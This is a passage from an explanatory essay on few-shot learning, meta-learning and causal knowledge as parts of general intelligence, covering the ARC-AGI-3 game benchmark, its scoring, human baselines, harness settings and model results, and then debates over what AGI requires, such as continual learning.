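A world model of this kind is not a full causal model. An agent might know how each control on the gadget affects both the lamp and the water, and so achieve any goal involving them, without knowing whether the lamp heats the water. It would need to know that only if somebody removed the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

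The world model can also be wrong about rare events. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the formula allows an error nearly five times that probability at depth 101 and δ = 0.1, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

The theorems concern what can be inferred from an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. Richens and colleagues stress that an agent may contain a world model without using it to plan. Neither theorem limits how much experience the agent may use to acquire its knowledge. An agent could meet the conditions of both after trillions of examples, or because a programmer had written the model into it, and still be unable to learn anything new. Sufficient robustness therefore implies causal knowledge, but neither implies few-shot learning or meta-learning.

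### Why a joint test is harder than three separate ones

A system can have one of the abilities without the others, so a tester might measure each one separately and combine the scores. But separate scores do not determine how often a system will succeed at tasks that require all three. Suppose a system passes each kind of test 90% of the time. It will have all three abilities on 90% of tasks if its failures all fall on the same tasks, 73% if the failures are independent, and 70% if they never coincide.

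Most unfamiliar tasks call on each ability more than once. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes will complete ten steps in a row only 35% of the time. Richens and colleagues likewise argue that planning for longer goals requires a more accurate world model because errors compound. An agent that compares its predictions with what happens can correct some of the errors it notices.

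Separate tests also spare the learner much of the work. The designers of a few-shot test pick the examples and state the question. In a meta-learning experiment, researchers usually mark where one task ends and the next begins. Dasgupta and colleagues told their agent which variables it could change and when to stop experimenting, and Lampinen and colleagues told theirs which variable to raise. Even the agents in the theorems know what has changed or what their goal is. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent without this help. The agent sees only its own history, so anything it knows about its situation has to be in its memory.

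Without such help, the agent has to decide what to learn next. Setting each of ten variables once takes ten experiments, and if the variables might work in pairs, there are also 45 pairs to try. Lampinen and colleagues gave an agent ten variables but marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment only on those. In a game without instructions, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, the agent must find out for itself which variables matter. It also may not know the goal yet, and the goal determines which experiments are worth doing.

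An early mistake can then spoil the later evidence. Someone who decides too soon that the lamp heats the water may spend the morning trying different lamps and learn nothing about the button. In a separate test of causal inference, she would have received the results of the right experiments. A tester who sees only that she failed to make tea cannot tell whether she generalised badly from what she saw, drew the wrong causal conclusion or chose the wrong thing to try, so the record of her attempts matters as much as the score.

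## ARC-AGI, a test that calls on all three

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten practice games and the other after a million. By this definition, the first program is more intelligent, unless its programmer had written a winning strategy into it. High skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by adding enough knowledge or practice.

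Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize to run tests based on this idea. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. To compare a machine with a person by this definition, a tester has to make their priors and experience as equal as possible. The ARC-AGI tests therefore use tasks that should be new to everyone and that need only "core knowledge", such as that objects persist and collide, that a closed shape has an inside, and that some things pursue goals.

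### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2

In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In a made-up example, the first pair starts with a large red shape and two small blue ones, and only the red shape remains. In the second pair, a large blue shape remains and two small red ones disappear, so the rule isn't "keep red". It could still be "keep the colour that appears once". In the third pair, a large yellow shape remains while a small yellow one and a small green one disappear, which leaves "keep the largest shape". ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2. Both tests mainly require few-shot learning, because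 the solver gets all the evidence at once and cannot experiment.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

ARC Prize believes that developers, intentionally or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models need to adapt much less during the test. In a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize gave the model the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours in the prompt. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those digits.

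### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games that come without instructions. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing happens until it acts. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game and should win.

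In the public game cd82, for instance, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint so as to copy a picture in the top left corner. Since nobody explains this, an agent has to find out:

1. which cells belong together as objects, and which objects it can control;
2. what each key does, for example that one turns the container and another applies the paint;
3. what counts as winning;
4. which sequence of actions leads there.

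It then moves on to the next level. Each game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have 183 in all, according to *Schema* (2026). The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far, often with something new.

Finding out what the keys do is causal inference by experiment, with each key press as an intervention. The undo key also lets an agent test some counterfactuals directly. The games involve no chance, so an agent that undoes a step and presses a different key sees exactly what would have happened if it had pressed that key instead.

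The agent uses few-shot learning when it generalises. After seeing a key rotate the container once or twice, it has to infer what the key will do in other positions. It could press the key fifty times to make sure, but its score depends on how few actions it needs.

The sequence of levels calls on something close to meta-learning, because an agent that has understood level 1 should find level 2 easier. But most of what it carries over is knowledge of that game, which is ordinary transfer. An agent has to learn a good general approach to unfamiliar games in training, and ARC-AGI-3 measures only the resulting speed. A model's notes last for only one game, so the test doesn't show whether playing nine games helps the model with the tenth.

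ARC Prize lists exploration, modelling, working out the goal and planning a route to it as separate parts of what the games test. The last two are not among the three abilities, so a low score could have a cause that has nothing to do with learning.

Perception is another possible cause. People see a picture, while most models receive its 4,096 cells as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper denies that perception is the limiting factor, because a model that failed a game on its own could solve it from the same text once people had designed a strategy for it. This is a good argument for those games, although some of the strategies may have worked by making the grid easier to read.

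ARC Prize also tried to rule out success by luck or familiarity. It aimed for games in which random play would solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for first levels. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

### The score and the human baseline

The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

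If people need 10 actions and an AI system needs 20, the system scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Because the ratio of human to AI actions is squared, slow trial and error scores almost nothing. In official runs, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes scores at least 4%. Only actions in the game count, and there is no limit on how long a model can think between them.

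Later levels carry more weight. In a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 of the score and the last for 6/21. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 29%, slightly more than the 25% for an agent that finishes the whole game with twice as many actions as people need.

ARC Prize has defined the number of "human actions" in two ways. At the launch in March 2026, it used the second-best player on each level, out of roughly ten people who tried the game, and capped the score for each level at 100%. In April it switched to the median player and raised the cap to 115%, though the score for a whole game still cannot exceed 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky player could distort the old baseline, and that a single slow level used to rule out a perfect score even for someone well ahead on all the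 others. The scores announced at the launch use the second-best player, while those for GPT-5.5 and all later models use the median. ARC Prize said the change affected scores by about half a percentage point.

The median covers only the people who completed the level. ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play, and accepted a game if at least two of them, usually out of ten, finished it. Among the public games, all ten players finished one, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Altogether, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, and a score of 100% is well above what an average person would get.

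momom2, a forum user who read the whole paper, called the contrast between "100%" for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose measures that were bound to produce it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* raises a similar objection to the earlier test, where typical people solve nearer half of the puzzles than all of them. The criticism of the headline figure is fair. But OpenAI, which had every reason to look for a low human score, still estimated that the average tester would get 48% on the public games. The gap in March was very large on any reasonable measure.

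### Under 1%

Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The paper's April version lists 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for Grok 4.20. A much simpler program did better in a 2025 preview competition, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. Its method involved little understanding of the games. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and used those predictions to try as many things as possible.

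ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two later models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the record of each run with a correct strategy, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out how it helped reach the goal. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never combined the effects of these interventions into a plan to turn the container, dip it and copy the picture.

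The models also started with the wrong priors. They mistook the unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and others they knew from training, and then used their actions to test those games' rules. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about key combinations as Breakout. Similarly, in the experiments with swapped labels, a few examples were not enough to overturn a strong expectation.

Sometimes a model won a level but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The first level was easy enough to win this way. The second required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept acting on the same theory and never recovered. A tester who looked only at the first level would have counted this as successful learning.

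Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory early and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to generate the right idea but then failed to stick to it. In a game built on mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect, then switched to ideas from Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### What a model should be allowed to remember

Some of this wandering may have come from the official harness, the test software that controls what a model can see and remember. OpenAI examined the harness after its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%, and published the results in July as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history was longer than 175,000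 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but neither setting gives the model any information about the games.

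OpenAI compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The comparison was unfair because OpenAI had used the easier public games, which ARC Prize doesn't use for its official scores. But OpenAI did have a legitimate complaint about the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software made for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer. He accepts that different companies' settings make scores harder to compare, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

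ARC Prize had good reasons for ruling out software made for the benchmark. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but left it at 0% on another. The high score reflected the designers' understanding of the first kind of game. With enough human help in the software, a tester can learn nothing about the model from the public games. ARC Prize itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

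ARC Prize now reports two results for a model when it can. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor reached 100% in the December results, but only with the adapter.

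| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's 99.9% is the score of an assembled system rather than of the model alone. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but that score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort. TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points higher, even with reasoning effort set to "none".

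TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline exaggerates. If memory alone produced the score, GPT-5.6 Sol should also have done very well once it could keep its reasoning, but it scored 38.3% on easier games. Most of the improvement since then must have come from the model.

The adapter is also closer to the conditions under which people played, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. In the Standard harness, a model is more like a player who forgets everything after each move and has to continue from her notes. Knowing what to write down is worth measuring, particularly for jobs that last longer than a model's memory, but it is a different skill from learning a game. Even in the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, which was higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average person on the easier public ones.

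The choice of harness can change which model comes first. On 4 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard results, almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the perfect score in the adapter.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra scored 98.6% when run with the adapter and maximum reasoning. In that run, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of the levels, and on average it needed 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize now finds that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play it about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to explore much more than people do, even in games that they eventually won.

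Astra's notes give some idea of what it had learned. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and its planned next moves. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

In a separate set-up, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program to compare the predicted state of the game with the actual one. Earlier agents often skipped this kind of check, and adding one in Yang and colleagues' crystal experiments raised accuracy from 48% to 60%. ARC Prize warns against comparing this set-up with human play, because the human testers had no computer to program.

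Other developers had already built such checks into their harnesses. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where teams report their own scores, one agent can act on a theory about the rules only once the theory reproduces everything that has happened so far in the game. It scored 99.9% on the public games in July. Another agent, which writes its theory as a program, tests the program and uses it to plan, scored 99%. These scores are weak evidence of how the agents would do on unseen games, but the method is a sensible remedy for the false theories of Opus 4.7. In the new system, the model does the check itself, without a person having to require it.

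### Practice on similar games

The semi-private games are not public, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. Its developer could still have trained it on thousands of similar games. The format has been public since ARC Prize released a preview in July 2025, and a developer can have a model generate new games, play them and learn from the successful attempts. ARC Prize tries to exclude systems prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

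The suspicion first arose over Claude Opus 5, whose score was almost four times the previous record. Anthropic did not explain the jump. The Decoder reported that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did no better than two other leading models. In a Witness game with common mechanics, its output described the hidden rules before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same genre, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

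ARC Prize's analysis contains no similar evidence about Astra, for or against. The competition does show how much special preparation can achieve. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system built for the purpose. The runners-up finished 1.4 points behind, according to their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. They also won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, a threshold nobody had reached the year before.

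Training a model on thousands of unfamiliar games, as AdA's developers did, counts as meta-learning, so it is not cheating in every sense. How far the result extends matters more, because a model that has become good at learning small grid games may be no quicker at learning to use an unfamiliar accounting program.

Chollet's definition would count the practice as experience and give the model less credit for its speed. ARC-AGI-3's score counts only the actions within a game, so a model that practised on a million similar games and one that had never seen a game could get the same score. The score also leaves out the earlier experience of the people tested, some of whom had presumably played video games for years. The test controls for experience by making the games as new as possible, but this works less well as developers learn what such games look like.

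### Cost

ARC-AGI-3 also leaves the cost of the model's reasoning out of its score. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, so the model cost about 20 to 25 times as much. The Standard run at maximum effort cost even more, at $26,098, because a model that doesn't retain its reasoning has to repeat much of it.

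These amounts are consistent with the claim that Astra learns from little experience, since computation between moves is not experience of the game. But "as efficiently as a human" describes only the number of actions, and a system can use a great deal of computation to save a few of them. The price may fall quickly. The community agent that scored 99% on the public games cost a reported $400 in total, or $16 per game, which is close to what the human players received.

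### What the games leave out

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as a test of whether AI can efficiently build causal world models and reach goals without specific instructions, and says that Astra "clears this bar". The evidence is strong, because Astra had to find the rules by acting, without being told the goal, and needed fewer actions than most successful players. A model that only repeated causal facts from its training text could not have done this in games that were new to it.

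But the games are an easy setting for causal inference. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and the agent can learn that effect from a single trial. A doctor, by contrast, learns very little about a treatment from seeing one patient recover. The agent also chooses its own actions, so it never faces the confounding in the kidney-stone data. It would need statistical judgement that ARC-AGI-3 hardly tests if a game had random events or if it could only watch.

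The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and people can usually finish them within 20 minutes. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. When it launched the test, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones.

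## Whether general intelligence requires the three, and whether they are enough

ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, although the benchmark's games involve all three abilities. AGI may need other abilities that short games with fixed rules cannot test. AGI may also be possible without one of the three.

### An argument that AGI needs all three

No single text makes the whole case for necessity, but its usual parts fit together as four premises:

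1. A general intelligence must handle tasks that nobody prepared it for.
2. Such tasks come with little data, so it must learn from a few examples.
3. No fixed prior suits all of them, so it must learn its priors from other tasks.
4. To act under new conditions, it must know what its actions will cause.

The argument sets no minimum level for any of the abilities. A machine that needed 50 examples where a person needs five could satisfy all four premises. The requirement to match human performance comes from the definition of AGI.

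### Tasks that nobody prepared for

In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) defend the first premise by arguing that if 100 tasks are too few to make a system general, then so are 101, and so on for any number. They conclude that a general system must cope with an unlimited range of tasks that nobody has defined in advance. The argument is flawed, since the same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap. Their examples are more persuasive. A household robot might come across a crying baby on the floor, or a hundred-dollar bill next to a spilled cup of coffee, and nobody could list all such situations beforehand.

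The best objection is that developers could train a model so broadly that hardly anything would be new to it. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) doubts that larger models alone will lead to AGI, but still calls their coverage of different tasks "triumphant". A model trained on every job in today's economy could meet a definition of AGI based on those jobs without learning anything more.

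But it would stop meeting that definition as products, laws and jobs changed. Familiar things also combine in unfamiliar ways. There are about 166 million ways to choose three elements from 1,000 familiar ones, and no training set covers them all. An office worker who did 20 tasks a day would meet a new one about once a week, even if 99% of the tasks were familiar. Broad training therefore makes new tasks rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Such training matters more if AGI only has to match people on *most* tasks, because a system could then fail at the new ones and still qualify.

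### Practice in simulation

A chess program can play a million games against itself before it plays an opponent. If a simulator can supply that much practice for any new task, the learner does not need to learn from only a few examples.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed reject this approach, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. They founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

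A simpler reply is that somebody must already know how a task works to write a simulator for it. The rules of chess are known, but nobody can simulate an unfamiliar kitchen gadget before finding out what its dial and button do. A learner could try the gadget a few times, build its own simulation and practise in that. EfficientZero V2 learned Atari games in roughly this way. The learner would still have to get the rules right from a few real trials, so this is itself a method of few-shot learning.

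Some new tasks come with plenty of data. A model that has never forecast a shop's sales might receive ten years of daily records, or about 3,650 examples. The second premise is therefore true of many new tasks but not all, and a general system would still have to handle the ones with little data.

### Where the priors come from

The usual support for the third premise is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues take the theorem to mean that no single learning method works best for every problem.

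A prior helps only if it suits the problems that occur. In the number game, for instance, half of the 2<sup>96</sup> sets that fitted the examples contained 32, so a learner that favours powers of two does no better than any other learner, averaged over all these sets.

The theorem doesn't show that a machine must learn its priors. Almost all of those 2<sup>96</sup> sets are arbitrary combinations that nobody would use, whereas real tasks have a lot in common. For example, objects persist, and causes come before effects. One fixed prior might be good enough for every task people care about, and engineers could supply it, as they did for handwriting in Bayesian Program Learning.

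Kriuk answers that engineers supply far more than people notice. For an ordinary machine-learning project, they make choices such as the kind of network, the size of the training steps and the preparation of the data. By his estimate, they rarely make fewer than 50 such choices. With a large pretrained model, he argues, people still choose the prompt, the documents to retrieve and the settings for fine-tuning. If they have to do this again for each new task, some of the generality comes from them. This objection is weaker against the best agents of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 without a prompt written for each one.

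Fixed and learned priors also overlap, because a learner can meta-learn without changing the prior it started with. Suppose it thinks that a mint might make fair coins or coins that favour heads. After ten coins from this mint that all favour heads, it will expect the eleventh to do so as well. Its expectations about the new coin come from the earlier ones, though its original prior is the same.

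General intelligence does not logically require meta-learning, because an engineer could in principle write a good enough prior for everything. In practice, priors written by engineers have covered narrow fields such as handwriting, while the broad priors of language models come from training on an enormous variety of text.

### Acting on predictions alone

A system can often act well by predicting what a competent person would do or by repeating what worked before. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all the artificial organisms of medium difficulty even though it misdiagnosed nearly half of them. People, the usual standard of general intelligence, also make basic causal mistakes when they can only observe and not intervene.

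However, "prediction" covers both association and intervention, the lower two of Pearl's levels. A system that succeeds under new conditions by predicting the results of its own actions already has the knowledge the fourth premise requires. A system that copies experts is reliable only under conditions the experts have met. Richens and Everitt's theorem also supports the premise, but only for agents that must cope with a very wide range of changes.

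The causal knowledge required can be modest. Peng and colleagues describe a monkey that wants bananas two metres up. It can't jump that high, so it climbs the tree. The monkey has to know what jumping and climbing would each achieve, but it doesn't need a theory of gravity or a method of adjusting for confounders in data. The premise therefore supports requiring an agent to know the effects of its actions, which is much less than expertise in causal inference.

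### Continual learning

An office assistant could learn any procedure from three examples, approach each new kind of task sensibly and understand what its actions will do, yet forget the whole day every evening. It would have the three abilities, but after a year in the job it would know no more about the firm than it did on its first morning.

The assistant lacks continual learning. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) lists learning step by step in real time among the essential requirements for AGI, along with the ability to adapt or unlearn old knowledge. Unlearning matters because some knowledge goes out of date. For example, an assistant that stores both last year's tax rate and this year's has to determine which one to use.

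Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. This can be a problem for the obvious solution, which is to keep training the model while people use it. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. Its answer to task A is *a* + *b*, and the right answer is 2. Its answer to task B is *a*, and the right answer is 0. Gradient descent trains the model on one task until the answer is right, then on the other.

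| Training | *a* | *b* | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Task A, then task B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both tasks together | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Training on task B spoils the answer to task A because both tasks use the weight *a*. The model can fit both tasks, as the last row shows, but while it trains on B alone, nothing in the data raises *b* to 2 to offset the change in *a*.

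One remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones, as in the last row of the table. For a large model, this means storing a lot of old data and repeating a lot of training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a separate module that keeps adjusting the model's weights to take in new experience. A network that trains for a very long time can also lose its ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. Sutton and his colleagues developed an algorithm called continual backpropagation for this second problem, and Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind it make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Nobody has yet shown this for a model as large as today's leading ones.

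Continual learning now gets so much attention partly because other gaps have narrowed. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten domains of human ability, GPT-5 did much better overall, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper describes this as a kind of amnesia and calls it perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

Developers work around the problem by giving a model a very long input or letting it write notes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes in the company's coding tool, Codex, when its input fills up, and can search earlier parts of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this use of long inputs a "contortion" because it is expensive and does not scale to tasks that build on weeks of experience.

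A good notebook may work much like a memory. An agent with well-organised notes could pass some of the paper's own tests, such as recalling the name of somebody it met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet by a standard discussed earlier in the week. Burnell and colleagues would accept that, since they judge how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of mechanism.

Notes work less well for skills. Burnell and colleagues point out that in people, learning a skill through practice can be separated from learning facts. Some people with amnesia get better at a task from day to day without remembering having practised it. A language model with a notebook has roughly the opposite condition, since it can look up what happened yesterday but has not become more fluent from yesterday's practice.

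Amnesia also raises doubt about whether general *intelligence* requires continual learning. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts and events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he could not have held an ordinary job. A machine that has to do people's work needs continual learning much more than one that only has to reason as well as people do at a given moment.

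### Bodies, goals and invention

Whether AGI needs physical skill depends even more on how it is defined. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Peng and colleagues also want an AGI to have a body, which may be virtual. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out movement and touch. A person who becomes paralysed does not lose their general intelligence, so physical skill seems necessary only if AGI has to do physical work.

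The three abilities also don't give a system its own goals. Peng and colleagues want an AGI to set its own tasks, so that a household robot, for example, would attend to a crying baby without being told to. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the goal of each game, but somebody has already told it to play and win. The requirement that an AGI set its own tasks is debatable, because many people would prefer a machine that waits to be asked.

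AI systems seem more capable of invention than they did a year ago. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this figure to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. AGI Society recounts that OpenAI has also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and the company then used Astra to verify it.

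These results are in mathematics, where a system can check an idea without waiting for an experiment. They don't show equal inventiveness in fields such as biology or business. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure creativity objectively, because what counts as a good new idea depends so much on the field.

### Learning games and doing paid work

Reliability is harder to dismiss. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra therefore fell short of the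 professional standard on nearly four projects out of five, although it scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning.

One reason may be that a client has to accept the project as a whole. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one with the same probability, independently of the others. An agent that completes 21% of projects would fail about 7.5% of the requirements. One that completes 41% would fail about 4.3%, and one that completes 90% would fail only about 0.5%. On this simple model, Claude Fable 5.2 would have to cut its errors to about an eighth to be as dependable as most clients would want, even if it had nothing left to learn about how to do the work.

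Other tests also suggest that success at unfamiliar games is only loosely connected to success at work. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was about eight times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same simple harness. In OpenAI's launch figures, scores for using a computer rose much less, from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and from 53.6% to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The score on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, rose more, from 18.1% to 41.4%. If slow learning had been the main obstacle in all these tasks, such a large improvement in learning should have raised every score more.

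However, the index compares each result with the work of a professional in that field, so it does not show that Astra is less general than a person. An accountant would do badly at most projects outside accounting, and a typical adult might well score lower than Astra. The index is a better test of whether AI can replace a workforce of specialists than of whether it matches one human mind. The index also doesn't identify which ability was missing when a project failed, which is why Burnell and colleagues recommend using tests of separate abilities alongside tests of complete jobs.

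### Definitions that choose other criteria

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten domains a tenth of the total score. The table shows how many percentage points, out of 10, each model earned in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
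| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The on-the-spot reasoning items come closest to testing few-shot learning. Finding the rule behind a set of patterns is worth 4 points, of which GPT-5 earned 2. Working out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback is worth 1 point, and GPT-5 earned none. Common-sense questions, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, test causal knowledge. Meta-learning is not scored separately, because no item measures whether a system learns faster after a series of related tasks.

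A system that failed every item on inferring rules and every item on storing new memories could still score as much as 85%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging hides such failures. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting all ten scores. Averaging also calls for caution about the claim in AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 was "roughly halfway to AGI", since the missing points may be much easier or much harder to gain than the first 57. Hendrycks and colleagues list no scores for later models on their project's website.

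Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds. A "Competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" AGI the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" AGI the 99th. A "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The systems of 2024 were only at the "Emerging" level.

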